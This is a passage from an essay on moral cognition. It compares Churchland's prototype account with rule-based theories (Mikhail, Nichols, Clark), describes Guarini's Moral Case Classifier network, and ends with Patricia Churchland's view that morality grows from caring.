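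The comparison with chess works well for the part of morality that resembles play, such as knowing how to console a particular friend, but less well for prohibitions. A chess master cannot say how she finds a strong move, but she can say exactly how a bishop moves, and someone who didn't know that would not be playing chess. "Don't take what belongs to someone else" may be more like the rule for bishops than advice on strategy, since most adults can state it even if they aren't especially good at dealing with people.

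A person who cannot state a rule may still be following one. Most English speakers say "a big red ball" and would find "a red big ball" odd, but few could state the word-order rule they are relying on.

### Slow neurons and fast chess programs

Chess also supplies the fourth argument. Early chess programs worked by following explicit instructions. They listed the legal moves, then the opponent's possible replies to each, then the possible answers to those, and scored the results. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one cycle of move and reply gives 30 × 30 = 900 sequences. Two cycles give

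30⁴ = 810,000,

and four cycles give 30⁸, or about 656 billion, which Churchland rounds up to a trillion. A computer that scores 100 million sequences a second would need about three hours to get through a trillion. Programmers cut this to seconds by ignoring unpromising moves and using faster machines.

A brain could not work like this. Churchland puts its limit at about a hundred cycles a second. At one sequence per cycle, looking two cycles of play ahead would take 2 hours and 15 minutes, and looking four ahead would take about 208 years. He also says that computers are a trillion times faster than brains, multiplying a millionfold advantage in cycles per second by a millionfold advantage in signal speed. This probably counts much of the same advantage twice, since signal speed helps determine how many cycles are possible per second. His conclusion that a chess master does not examine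 hundreds of thousands of sequences one after another in five seconds holds without the larger figure.

Artificial networks have since shown that strong play doesn't require such an examination. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million weights on positions from ten million games. It scores each legal move and plays the best one, without trying out any replies. In fast online games against people, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Churchland had no such example when he argued that chess masters must be doing something other than a search, and this network makes it much more plausible that trained connections could guide their play.

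However, the network's success is only a limited argument against rules. It learned from the scores of Stockfish, a conventional chess program that searches very deeply, so Stockfish had already done the searching. Ordinary program code still determines which moves are legal. A trained network may also do more than match positions to familiar types. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network of another strong program, Leela Chess Zero. In positions selected for the purpose, a simple classifier could identify the best move two turns ahead from the network's activation patterns with 92 percent accuracy, and interfering with those patterns harmed the network's choice of its present move. Nobody had programmed the network to look ahead, so training alone can apparently produce an orderly procedure. Perhaps it could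 also produce something like a moral rule.

### Mikhail's moral grammar

The legal scholar and philosopher John Mikhail has made the most developed case that people do follow moral rules, mostly without knowing it. In *Universal Moral Grammar* (2007) and *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), he compares moral judgement to grammar as Noam Chomsky describes it. A child can soon judge whether a sentence she has never heard is grammatical, using rules she cannot state. Mikhail thinks people judge new actions as forbidden, permissible or obligatory in much the same way.

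On his account, the mind first turns a description of an event into a structured one. It puts the events in order, works out what caused what, marks the effects as good or bad, and identifies which were the person's goal, which were means to it and which were side effects. It then applies the rules, which include bans on deliberately killing or striking someone, and the principle of double effect, an old idea from Catholic moral theology. This principle permits a harmful act if the harm is a foreseen side effect and not the goal or the means, the good outweighs it, and no better option exists.

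The evidence comes from trolley cases, in which a runaway train will kill five people unless someone acts in a way that kills one. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), Marc Hauser, Fiery Cushman and colleagues, including Mikhail, put such cases to thousands of volunteers online.

| What the person does to save the five | How the one person dies | Share who called it permissible |
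|---|---|---|
| Turns the train onto a side track | He happens to be on the track | 85% |
| Turns it onto a loop that leads back to the five | A heavy object stops the train, and he is standing in front of it | 72% |
| Turns it onto the same loop | His own body stops the train | 56% |
| Pushes a man off a footbridge | His own body stops the train | 12% |

The two loop cases are the most informative. The person makes the same movement in both, the same number of people die, and a bystander would see nearly the same scene. But in one case the plan works only because the train hits a man, and in the other it would work just as well without him. Fewer people judged the first permissible, as the principle of double effect predicts. Most of those who judged a pair of cases differently could not give a reason that accounted for the difference, so they seemed sensitive to a distinction they could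 not state.

The results fit the principle only in part. It forbids using a man's body to stop the train, yet 56 percent allowed this in the loop case. Nor can it explain the drop to 12 percent in the footbridge case, since the man is a means in both. Joshua Greene and colleagues found a likely cause in *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009), where people objected more to a deliberate killing when the killer used the force of his own muscles. Few moralists would defend that distinction as a principle. It looks more like what Churchland would expect, since shoving someone to his death closely resembles a typical murder.

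Prototypes could also explain the loop cases if the activation space had a dimension for whether a harm is a means or a side effect. But a network would then need to work out the structure of a plan before placing it in the space, so Churchland's theory would include most of Mikhail's first step. The figures that decline steadily from 85 to 12 percent count how many people said yes, and each of those people may have been applying a sharp rule. The decline therefore doesn't favour prototypes, even though nearness to a prototype comes in degrees and a ban does not.

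### Learning a rule from a few examples

Mikhail argues that part of this grammar must be innate, because children draw distinctions that nobody teaches them. The philosopher Shaun Nichols agrees that people have rules but thinks they can learn them. His book *Rational Rules* (2021) collects experiments on how people might learn them.

A child may have to work out whether a rule forbids only doing harm or also letting it happen. If she hears that Tom was naughty because he put his toys on the stairs, the rule could be that one mustn't put toys there. It could also be that one mustn't let toys be there, whoever put them down. This second rule is broader because it also applies to a child who walks past her brother's toys. Nobody tells her which rule is right, but she can make a sensible guess by noticing which examples never come up.

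The reasoning is a matter of probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the narrow rule covers 10 kinds of conduct and the broad rule covers the same 10 and 10 more. If examples come at random from whatever the true rule forbids, any particular one has a chance of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/20 under the broad one. After three examples that fit both rules, the narrow rule is favoured by

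(1/10)³ ÷ (1/20)³ = 8 to 1.

If the child began with no preference between the two rules, she should now be 8/9, or about 89 percent, sure of the narrow one. If the broad rule were in force, it would be a suspicious coincidence that no child had merely left toys lying about. A single scolding for walking past the toys would rule out the narrow rule.

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols and colleagues taught adults invented rules by describing people who had broken them. When all the examples were of people who had brought about an outcome, participants mostly concluded that allowing it was no violation. One example was enough for them to conclude this, although by the arithmetic above it should make the narrow rule only twice as likely as the broad one. People must therefore have expected a narrow rule from the start. Alisabeth Ayars and Nichols suggest in *Moral Empiricism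 and the Bias for Act-Based Rules* (2017) that people learn this expectation, since most of the rules they meet are about what they do. Participants who had first learned three rules against allowing something were more likely to think the next rule also forbade allowing an outcome.

These experiments do not show that the mind stores moral rules as sentences. The participants were adults who read their examples in English and had followed rules all their lives. The probability calculation comes from research on how children learn the meanings of words, and would work as well for learning the boundaries of a category. Churchland could accept it as a description of how a prototype forms. He would have more trouble explaining how quickly the participants learned, because the networks he describes learn by tiny adjustments over many rounds, and these people learned from a single case.

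Another result is harder for Churchland to explain. In *Unspoken Rules* (2018), Nichols and Gerald Gaus taught some people only what a made-up community prohibited, and others only what it permitted. They then asked about actions the lessons hadn't mentioned. People who had learned prohibitions assumed these actions were allowed, while people who had learned permissions assumed they were forbidden. If people judged only by similarity to familiar examples, they should have been unsure about actions unlike any of those examples. They seem to have used a general assumption about how sets of rules work.

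### What unconscious rules escape

The first three of Churchland's arguments don't count against rules of this kind. If a rule need not be a sentence, then an animal without language might have one, Aunt Betty might have kept hers, and an expert might follow one that she can't put into words. Churchland's evidence counts against stated rules, but it leaves open whether any of the three had the other kind.

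A brain that went through a list of rules one by one would be too slow even if the rules were unconscious, because neurons are no faster when we are unaware of what they are doing. A defender of rules therefore has to suppose that many rules apply at the same time, each taking effect as soon as its conditions are met. That is possible, but it also describes a neural network fairly well, so the two theories begin to look like accounts of one system at different levels of detail.

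In his reply to Clark, reprinted in *Neurophilosophy at Work* (Churchland 2007), Churchland makes a further argument that applies even to unconscious rules. He argues that a rule is useless to someone who cannot already recognise the things it mentions. A ban on stealing does not help a child who cannot tell whether Johnny is taking the banana or just moving it out of the way. One could add a rule for recognising theft, but that rule would mention other things to recognise, and so on. At some point a person has to recognise something without a rule. Kant himself accepted that no further rules govern the application of rules. Mikhail's theory also depends on such recognition, because its first step is to turn a scene into causes, aims and side effects, and most of the difficulty lies in that step.

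Recognition has trouble with relations such as ownership, which rules handle easily. The lunchroom theft depended on whose banana it was, and Churchland did not explain how a network stores that. A rule against taking other people's belongings without their consent covers any object and any owner, including those new to the child. People probably need both recognition and the ability to generalize in this way. Particularists dispute whether the general part of this knowledge ever amounts to a moral principle.

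### Clark's case for public language

Clark accepts Churchland's view that trained networks do the recognising, but he objects that Churchland treats moral language as a faint copy of the knowledge already in the network. He first made this objection in 1996, about decisions that people make together. *Word and Action* (Clark, 2000) extends it to the thinking of a single person.

One argument for moral language is that people need it to make decisions together. Three sisters who have to agree on who will look after their father may each read the situation sensitively, but none can inspect the others' activation patterns. They have to say, in rough summaries, that one is exhausted, another feels taken for granted, and the third can pay but cannot travel. Then they make proposals and amend them. Clark's own examples are the debates about euthanasia and about legal limits on what people do online.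 Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who also think of morality as expert skill, regard moral slogans as aids for beginners. Clark answers that experts need such sentences too, because a large part of moral life is finding arrangements that people with different needs can accept.

He then argues that words help each person to learn. A network easily picks up surface features of its examples, but struggles with patterns made up of relations. A poker player might hold 9, 10, jack, queen, king in one hand and 10, jack, queen, king, ace in the next. Once she labels both "straight", she can easily see their likeness. Clark thinks words such as "promise", "right" and "duty" do this for conduct. Lending a neighbour a ladder and appearing as a witness look quite different, but a person may do either to keep a promise.

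Clark's main evidence comes from chimpanzees. Researchers trained some of them to associate one plastic token with pairs of identical objects, such as two cups, and another token with pairs of different objects, such as a cup and a shoe. These chimpanzees could then judge whether two pairs showed the same relation, as two cups and two shoes do, since both are pairs of identical objects. Chimpanzees without the token training could not learn the task. Clark conjectures that the trained animals recalled a token for each pair and compared the tokens, which turned a hard problem into an easy one.

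Later work weakens the claim that such problems cannot be solved without symbols. In 2011, Joël Fagot and Roger Thompson reported that some baboons learned to match relations without tokens, though it took them many thousands of trials. Labels may therefore make relations much easier to learn without being necessary. That could still matter a great deal for morality, because a child would never learn what a promise is if it took thousands of broken ones.

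Words also help people hold on to a thought. Someone who has resolved in words not to discuss a friend's illness can return to that sentence when she is tempted to tell a good story, even as her sense of the situation shifts with the company and the wine. She can also examine the resolution and ask whether it should cover the friend's husband. Clark thinks much self-criticism is an inner version of arguments people have had aloud. He compares moral sentences to a rake and a plough, tools that extend what a farmer can do rather than poor copies of her skill.

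This was not a claim that people think in English. In a later paper, *Material Symbols*, Clark (2006) sets aside both that idea and the more common one that the brain translates each sentence into an inner code with the same content. He looks for a third option, in which the brain's own processes use words without translating them.

Clark's closest parallel is arithmetic. Infants and many animals can tell two things from three and see roughly which of two heaps is larger, but telling 52 from 53 takes numerals. Clark draws on the psychologist Stanislas Dehaene's account, in which people do arithmetic by combining a rough inborn sense of number with the symbols their culture gives them. He suggests that moral thinking similarly combines a feel for situations with a shared vocabulary.

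The vocabulary can also change what people argue about. Courts have long recognised a patient's right to refuse treatment. Clark observes that if they come to call it a "right to die", it becomes easier to argue that a doctor may help someone to die, though the patients and their illnesses are the same. The label brings out an existing pattern, but it also makes people more likely to extend it in one particular way, which might be a mistake.

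Aunt Betty's case seems compatible with Clark's view. She had acquired her moral categories over decades with the help of words, and the people she lived among went on talking. Clark would also expect recognition to be enough for sharing pastries and comforting a child. He would predict trouble if she had to help settle a quarrel over a will, but there is no record of such a test.

By Clark's argument, language models also differ from the networks Churchland had in mind. The face network learned from photographs, without words. A language model learns from a vast amount of moral talk, including labels, arguments and the written rules that some developers add in later training. If Clark is right that such talk makes hidden patterns easier to find, a language model has an advantage over the face network. In people, though, the words build on an existing feel for situations. A model that starts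 from text has to get that feel from the words themselves, if it gets it at all.

### What Churchland conceded and what he did not

Churchland's reply, published alongside Clark's paper in 2000, opens by calling Clark's paper a step forward "from which there should be no retreat". Churchland grants that an account of moral thinking must include the language and institutions around the brain. Rules, Churchland says, let a society store useful advice for far longer than a lifetime, discuss that advice and apply it to particular cases, and identify and punish violations consistently.

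Churchland points out that philosophers usually placed moral rules inside the person, as part of the machinery that produces her actions, while Clark places them in conversations, law books and courts. Churchland compares Clark's rules to pencil and paper, which people use to add up large numbers because it is easier and more reliable than doing it in their heads. He can therefore accept these rules without giving up anything he had said about brains. He also thinks that people mostly turn to them when their ordinary dealings have gone wrong.

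In one respect, Churchland credits public rules with more than Clark did. He compares the laws in Exodus, which prescribe death for witches and include nothing about the care of children, with those of a modern country, and concludes that humanity has made great moral progress. He concedes that most of this progress is in institutions, and that the average North American is probably little better as a person than the average inhabitant of the ancient Near East. This concession is awkward for him. If moral knowledge is a skill stored in connection strengths, and those strengths have hardly improved, then either moral knowledge has hardly grown or much of it is outside people's brains.

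He also expects the public vocabulary to change. Courts and schools still explain people's behaviour by their beliefs and desires. He hopes that brain science will eventually supply better concepts, as astronomers did once they stopped putting the earth at the centre. People would then continue their discussions using the new concepts.

Churchland holds that moral thinking existed before language. Baboon troops and wolf packs share, compete fairly, form alliances, betray one another and drive out offenders. He regards these as moral dealings, and thinks human beings have added a powerful set of tools to an ability that was already there.

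Clark answered in a short paper, *Making Moral Space* (2000). He agrees that rules depend on recognition, that no list of them could capture everything a good person knows, and that there has been moral progress. But he denies that getting along skilfully in a group amounts to morality. Moral thinking, as he understands it, includes giving reasons for one's actions, asking whether one's desires are acceptable, and looking for solutions that take account of other people's points of view. All of this requires talk. He thinks a wolf that gets on well with its pack is not being moral, just as an animal that can tell three berries from two is not doing mathematics.

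Churchland and Clark also disagree about what moral progress is. Churchland thinks people make moral progress by getting better at managing an increasingly complicated social world, while Clark thinks they make it by becoming more responsive to one another's needs and reasons. Clark admits that the results would often look alike. They would differ in a society that ran smoothly because those at the bottom had learned not to complain. Clark could condemn that society immediately, whereas Churchland would first have to show that it was not really running well.

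Clark says he cannot imagine a future morality in scientific terms in which people no longer exchange reasons in something like sentences, but he adds that a failure of imagination is not an argument. He also admits that his evidence consists of a couple of illustrations that have nothing to do with morality. He suspects that no experiment will decide between him and Churchland, because the answer depends on which parts of moral life one considers most important, and that may itself be a moral question.

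He is probably right about the wolves, since two people could agree on everything a wolf does and still disagree about whether to call it moral. Other parts of the dispute are open to evidence. Researchers could use pictures or short films, without words, to test whether people with severe aphasia still give weight to intentions, keep to an agreement when it becomes inconvenient, or notice when shares that look equal are unfair because people's needs differ.

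## Whether trained networks do without moral principles

A person who cannot state a moral rule might still judge by general principles. Generalists think that sound moral judgement depends on such principles, and particularists deny it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, particularists regard principles as "at best crutches" and think that relying on them may lead to moral mistakes.

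The best-known particularist, the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy, suggested that neural networks could explain how people learn right from wrong without principles. The dispute therefore depends partly on what a trained network contains. The philosopher Marcello Guarini (2013) trained a small network on moral cases and examined its internal workings.

### A feature that changes direction

Lying usually counts against an act. But in a card game built on bluffing, the rules let players deceive one another, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* observes that a lie may even count in favour of a move because it makes the game more exciting. Dancy thinks that reasons in general can work this way, so that the same feature can count for an act in one context, against it in another, and not at all in a third. Philosophers call this view holism about reasons. Atomists,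 by contrast, hold that a feature that counts against an act in one case does so in every case.

The bluffing game is a problem even for modest principles. An absolute principle against lying rules out every lie, even one that saves a life. Under a contributory standard, lying only counts against an act, so a lie that saves a life can be allowed because saving the life may count for more. But when a player bluffs, lying does not seem to count against the act at all.

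An atomist can insist that lying still counts slightly against the bluff but that the players' enjoyment outweighs it. Particularists answer that this assumes what is in dispute. A better reply is to restate the standard more carefully, so that lying counts against an act unless everyone involved has agreed to a game of deception. This is still a principle, though it lets the significance of lying change with context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) makes the general point that holism leaves room for principles as long as someone could write down how context changes the force of reasons. On one reading, Kant was a holist of this kind about happiness, since he thought that promoting someone's happiness counts in an act's favour only when the moral law permits it.

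Much then depends on whether the list of exceptions ever ends. In *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?* (2020), Tsu tries to complete such a list for promises. Keeping a promise counts in favour of an act, unless someone forced you to make it. But if I force you to promise not to harm innocent people, keeping that promise still counts. Keeping a promise to kill a friend's enemy does not, and neither does keeping one that the other person has released you from. Tsu doubts that anyone could keep track of all the exceptions for every morally relevant feature. The generalists Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply that the list must be manageable, or else wise people could not judge new situations as reliably as they do.

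### The problem of learning from examples

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith raised a different objection in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They assume, as nearly everyone does, that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. Suppose that N₁ is a complete non-moral description of one right act and its circumstances, N₂ a description of another, and so on. Then any act that fits a description on this list is right. This is not yet a principle, because the list may be endless and its items may have nothing in common.

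Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that if right acts had nothing in common, nobody could learn what "right" means. A child meets only a limited number of right acts, and these would not help her recognize the next one. Yet children do learn the word and apply it to new cases. If right acts do share a pattern, the child can pick it up, but then there is a general connection between non-moral features and rightness, which the three philosophers count as a moral principle. Particularists therefore seem to have to accept that moral learning is impossible or admit that principles exist.

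Dancy (1999), in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, rejects the argument. He accepts that examples must be similar in some way for people to learn from them, but denies that only a generalist can accept the kind of similarity required. His model is the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's theory of prototypes. Birds typically fly and have feathers, but penguins cannot fly and some chicks have no feathers yet. A child learns the typical properties and counts a penguin as a bird because it has enough of them. She could learn "right" in the same way, without finding any property that all right acts share.

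Dancy thought neural networks might show how this happens. A network follows rules of a sort, such as the procedure that adjusts its weights, but these rules contain nothing about promises or killing. Churchland used networks in much the same way, and Tsu treats him as an ally of the particularists.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith had already replied that having enough of the typical features is itself a pattern, although it takes the form of a list of alternatives. Tsu objects that such a list cannot explain why some members of a category are more typical than others. A robin and a penguin both satisfy the list for "bird", but the robin is the better example because it is closer to the prototype.

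This is a good objection to a plain list, but a generalist can describe a pattern that comes in degrees. She can say that an act is wrong to the extent that it resembles certain typical wrongs in certain respects, some of which matter more than others. A trained network contains a pattern of this kind, since its finite set of weights determines an output for every possible input. A network therefore shows at most that people may learn a pattern nobody could put into words, not that they learn without one.

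Whether such a pattern counts as a principle depends partly on what principles are for. If they are meant to guide people, they must be short enough for people to use. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), Guarini relies on the idea of a "surveyable" standard, one of limited length and complexity. He later explains that a standard is surveyable if it can serve as a premise in someone's practical reasoning. The weights of a large network would not be surveyable, but a short description of what they do might be.

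### The Moral Case Classifier

Guarini's network, the Moral Case Classifier, has eight input units, 24 hidden units, 24 context units and one output unit. Its cases involve two people, Jack and Jill, and two actions, killing and allowing to die. A case can also include any of six motives, such as revenge or self-defence, and any of eight consequences, such as the rescue of many innocent people. Each phrase has its own pattern of activity across the input units.

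The network receives a case one phrase at a time. After each phrase, it copies the activity of its hidden units to the context units, which feed it back to the hidden units along with the next phrase. The context units serve as a working memory, so the final activation pattern reflects the whole case. If every context unit connects to every hidden unit, as is usual in this design, the network has (8 × 24) + (24 × 24) + 24 = 792 adjustable weights. Guarini trained it to output 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones.

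Guarini compared two ways of training the network. In what he calls straight training, the correct output stays at 0 until the last phrase of a case has arrived, and the network receives a verdict only then. In training by subcases, it also receives verdicts on shorter versions of the case along the way. For example, if Jill kills Jack in self-defence and many innocent people suffer, the network receives a verdict on the killing in self-defence before the suffering is added. Jackson, Pettit and Smith describe people as judging in a similar way. We may think an act wrong when we hear that someone broke a promise, change our minds when we learn that breaking it saved a life, and change them back when we learn that many more people died as a result.

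Training by subcases was always faster than straight training, and it worked on some networks that straight training could not train. Guarini used it for all the results that follow, with 59 cases for training and another 267 for testing.

Guarini then examined the hidden layer, where each of the 326 cases corresponds to a point in a 24-dimensional space. Nobody can picture such a space, so he used a standard technique called principal component analysis. The first principal component is the direction in which the points are most spread out. The second is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. He drew each case as a cone whose position, size, tilt and colours showed 14 components at once.

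The permissible and impermissible cases lay towards opposite ends of the first component, as one would expect, since the network was trained to tell them apart. The order of the cases within each group is more informative. In general, the more a case involved features such as killing, revenge or the suffering of many innocent people, the further it lay towards the impermissible end. Self-defence, relief from extreme suffering and escape from an imposed burden moved cases towards the permissible end.

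Other components reflected finer similarities. Permissible cases scored high on the fifth component if someone escaped an imposed burden or many innocent people were saved, and higher still if both happened. Guarini had given the network verdicts but no information about which cases were alike, so this similarity space was a by-product of learning to classify. He notes that adults rarely tell children in any detail which situations are alike, yet children come to recognise the similarities.

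### A killing that resembled the permissible cases

Guarini based some of the cases on Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1971 argument about abortion. She asks you to imagine that someone has kidnapped you and connected you to a famous violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson thinks you may disconnect yourself. She compares this with abortion after rape, where force has also made one life depend on another. Critics answer that disconnecting yourself would only let the violinist die, whereas abortion kills the fetus.

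The verdicts used to train the network matched the critics' view that allowing someone to die to escape an imposed burden is permissible, but killing someone for the same purpose is not. The trained network gave these verdicts on new cases too. But when Guarini measured distances in the hidden layer, one of the killings was closer to the group of permissible cases than to the impermissible group.

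His measure was Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how widely a group is scattered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cases lie along a single line. The permissible ones centre on 0 with a standard deviation, or typical distance from the centre, of 4. The impermissible ones centre on 10 with a standard deviation of 1. A new case falls at 6. In ordinary distance it is 6 from the permissible centre and only 4 from the impermissible one. Mahalanobis distance divides each figure by the group's standard deviation:

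permissible: 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5  impermissible: 4 ÷ 1 = 4

By this measure the new case is closer to the permissible group. A distance of 6 is unremarkable in a group so scattered, while a distance of 4 is far outside a group so compact. With more dimensions, the measure also allows for the way they vary together. The formula is

*D* = √((*x* − *m*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*x* − *m*)),

where *x* is the case, *m* is the centre of the group, and *S* is a table showing how much each dimension varies and how far each pair of dimensions rises and falls together.

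The mismatch between verdict and distance suggests how an argument from analogy might persuade someone. A woman may condemn abortion after rape, accept disconnecting the violinist, and still have an uneasy sense that the two are alike. If her moral space resembled the network's, Thomson would be pointing out a likeness already present in it, and she might change her verdict to fit.

### Contributory standards in the weights

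Guarini concludes that the network's weights contained contributory standards, although he had not programmed any. To support this, he tested features separately. Training had not included the bare case "Jack kills Jill", and the network classified cases of this kind as impermissible. He then replaced the action with a pattern absent from its training, in effect a blank, and added that freedom from an imposed burden resulted. The network classified this as permissible. Killing thus seemed to count against an act, and freedom from an imposed burden seemed to count in its favour.

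Simple addition can reproduce these verdicts. The table uses invented contributions of −3 for killing, −1 for allowing to die and +2 for escaping an imposed burden. A negative total means the act is impermissible.

| Case | Network's verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Killing alone | Impermissible | −3 |
| Blank action, with escape from a burden | Permissible | +2 |
| Killing, with escape from a burden | Impermissible | −3 + 2 = −1 |
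| Allowing to die, with escape from a burden | Permissible | −1 + 2 = +1 |

Guarini's claim is weaker than the table suggests, because he thinks the direction of each contribution is fixed but its size can vary with the rest of the case. Planning a killing in advance makes it worse when a bank robber does it, but may make it less bad in a just war, where careful planning keeps the killing within limits. He explains the mismatch between verdict and distance in a similar way. One set of the network's weights produces the hidden pattern, and another turns that pattern into an output. He suggests that escape from a burden outweighs killing in the first set and killing outweighs escape in the second, while each keeps its direction in both.

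The mismatch may have a simpler cause. The output unit uses one fixed weighted sum of the hidden activity, so its output depends on a case's position in only one direction through the space, whereas Mahalanobis distance depends on position in every direction. A case can therefore resemble the permissible group in many ways that don't affect the output. It can also have a smaller Mahalanobis distance to that group just because the group is more scattered, as in the example on the line. Either would explain the result without any change in how much killing counts.

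A holist could object to the whole approach by saying that killing to escape a burden is an indivisible unit whose parts contribute nothing separately. Guarini replies that nothing would then explain the arrangement of the hidden layer, in which adding a killing generally moves a case towards the impermissible end, and killing to escape a burden lies closer to the permissible cases than to killing for money. Uneven training does not explain it, because the training set had four cases of killing to escape a burden and four of allowing death for the same purpose. The test set had 33 of each. He adds that a system that stored every combination as a separate unit would be a huge lookup table, unable to classify new cases.

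That is a strong argument against indivisible units, but Dancy does not believe in them. He accepts that features count for or against an act by default, and that context can reverse or cancel this. On his view, we should expect a network in which killing tends to count against an act. The evidence from the hidden layer is therefore mainly evidence against a more extreme holism than Dancy's.

Guarini uses a thought experiment to argue against Dancy's own version. A large man is stuck in the only exit from a cave, and everyone inside will die unless the way is cleared. In one case they have to kill him, in another they have to wound him gravely, and in a third they only have to ask him to push a little harder. Even someone who thinks all three acts are permissible is likely to find the killing more like the wounding than like the request. If the need to save everyone cancelled the badness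 of killing, there would be nothing against either the killing or the request, and the two should seem much more alike. The better explanation is that the badness of killing still counts, but the lives saved outweigh it.

This is convincing about killing. But Dancy can allow that a few features always count the same way, as long as most don't. Lying is still a plausible example of one that doesn't, since it may count differently in a bluffing game.

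Networks can also learn features of that sort. Suppose one hidden unit is active whenever there is a lie, and another only when the lie is told in a bluffing game. If the output adds −1 for the first unit and +2 for the second, a lie outside a game scores −1 and a lie within one scores −1 + 2 = +1. Training can produce weights like these. A network trained on such cases would be an example of holism about lying, but it would not refute generalism, because a short principle with one exception describes the same weights.

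### What the designer supplied

Guarini decided which verdicts counted as correct for the training cases. If he reached them by weighing a few considerations that always count in the same direction, a network that learned to reproduce them would probably reflect that weighing. Training by subcases may have added to the effect. Because the network was trained on verdicts for partial descriptions, it could reduce its errors by keeping something like a running score that each new phrase could raise or lower. The orderly standards in the hidden layer may therefore result partly from how he trained it.

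He also chose the input features, so the network received "kills" ready-made and never had to recognise a killing, let alone tell theft from taking back one's own lunch. Churchland thought that most moral skill lies in this kind of recognition. The Moral Case Classifier tests only the judgement that follows once someone or something has picked out the morally relevant features.

Guarini discusses a related weakness in his own network. In his example, one person rapes another, and a third person enslaves a fourth. The two descriptions have no phrase in common, so a network like his has no basis for treating them as similar beyond their shared verdict. A person who learns the concept of autonomy, the ability to direct one's own life, may suddenly see that both acts violate it. To learn this concept, the network would need further training on redescribed cases, perhaps on its entire training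 set. Guarini doubts that this slow process could explain such a sudden change. Churchland's "click", in which a scene falls under a different prototype, does not explain it either, because the person has to acquire the category first.

The choice of distance measure matters less to Guarini's conclusion. He knows of no research on which measure best fits people's judgements of moral similarity, and says he would accept another if it did better. His main point is that, on any measure, the similarity of two cases must depend on what is in them. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how complicated the dependence is. He describes a possibility between generalism and particularism, in which features have strong general tendencies that a learner needs, but with too many qualifications to list in words. Moral learning would then require something general, as generalists say, that nobody could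 state fully, as particularists say. Guarini does not claim that his network works this way, and it is probably too simple to do so.

### Principles that work without being stated

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons defend a similar idea about people in *Morphological rationalism and the psychology of moral judgment* (2007). They argue that the information in a moral principle can be built into the lasting structure of someone's mind and influence her judgements automatically. She need not bring the principle to mind, even unconsciously. In a network, the principle would shape judgements through the weights, without any activation pattern that stands for it.

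They compare moral judgement to getting a joke, which takes a great deal of background knowledge, though the listener laughs at once without thinking of any of it. Their moral example is a professor called Nicholas, who is leaving his office to finish an overdue article when he sees a struggling student coming upstairs the day before an exam. Nicholas hesitates, then goes back in to help. If asked later, he could say that a student's future matters more than a minor deadline. He would say that this principle explained his decision, but that he had not recited it to himself.

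These principles have exceptions, and Horgan and Timmons, in *Illuminating Reasons*, think the exceptions are too varied to list completely. In *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009), they argue that exceptionless principles cannot fully capture morality and that people can master it without them. This view is close to Dancy's, but unlike him, they hold that principles with exceptions both justify particular judgements and help to produce them.

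Their evidence comes largely from what moral judgement feels like. When people explain a judgement they have just made, the explanation usually seems to fit. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues instead that most moral judgements come from gut feeling and that people make up their reasons afterwards. We cannot easily use this feeling of fit to decide between the two views, because an invented reason might feel just as fitting as a real one.

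The philosopher Christian Miller finds Horgan and Timmons's account more plausible than Haidt's, but worries that it may leave people unable to know what motivates them. He cites a review of 48 studies of whether people help someone in need. In studies where the other bystanders worked for the experimenters, 75 percent of participants helped when alone, but fewer than 53 percent helped in a group. Few people would give the presence of others as their reason for not helping. If influences like this work without people's awareness, as principles do on Horgan and Timmons's account, a person who sincerely cites a principle may be wrong about what produced her judgement.

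Artificial networks have an advantage here because researchers can examine and alter their workings without relying on self-reports. Researchers can also test whether a principle merely describes a network's behaviour or corresponds to something that produces it. If "killing counts against an act" corresponds to something in the network, then weakening the activity that represents killing should make the network's verdicts more lenient across many cases. Guarini's blank action was a step towards this test, although it changed the network's input and not its internal activity. Researchers have since tried altering the internal activity that represents moral concepts in language models.

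Guarini's network of 57 units learned from examples to classify cases in a way that contributory standards describe well, although no one had stated those standards to it. Even a network this small is enough to show that such learning is possible. So the fact that a network learned without being given principles does not show that what it learned contains none. But Dancy claims that moral thought does not depend on principles, and one network that appears to have some cannot show that every competent judge needs them.

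The network also cannot show which principles are correct. If Guarini had reversed every verdict in the training set, the same procedure could have produced an equally orderly space in which killing and revenge counted in favour of an act.

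## The view that moral knowledge requires caring

Guarini's network would have learned reversed verdicts as easily as the real ones, because it did not care what happened to Jack or Jill. A child is harder to train that way because she hates being hurt and soon gets upset when she sees her brother hurt. Patricia Churchland thinks morality grows out of this kind of concern. If she is right, a system could sort acts correctly and still lack something that moral knowledge requires.

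### From attachment to conscience

Patricia Churchland set out her account in *Braintrust* (2011) and developed it in *Conscience* (2019). In a shorter statement, *The Neurobiological Platform for Moral Values* (2015), she says that morality depends on four brain processes that work together: caring, learning the local social practices, recognising what others want and feel, and solving problems in a social setting. She thinks other animals have all four, though probably none has developed them as far as humans.

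Churchland traces caring to the difficulty of finding enough food. In Jones-Dilworth's *Q&A with Dr. Patricia Churchland*, she explains that a warm-blooded animal must eat about ten times as much, gram for gram, as a cold-blooded one. One way to find that much food is to be clever, which requires learning a lot after birth. Mammals are therefore born immature and would die if nobody looked after them.

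Evolution met this need by extending the brain circuits that keep an animal alive. In *Morality*, Patricia Churchland (2010) describes how pain, fear and pleasure, which had served "me", came to serve "mine" as well. Mothers began to feel distress when separated from their young and comfort when close to them. In some species, this attachment later came to include mates, relatives and other members of the group. "Attachment begets caring, and caring begets conscience," Churchland writes in *Conscience*, as quoted in the magazine Orbiter.

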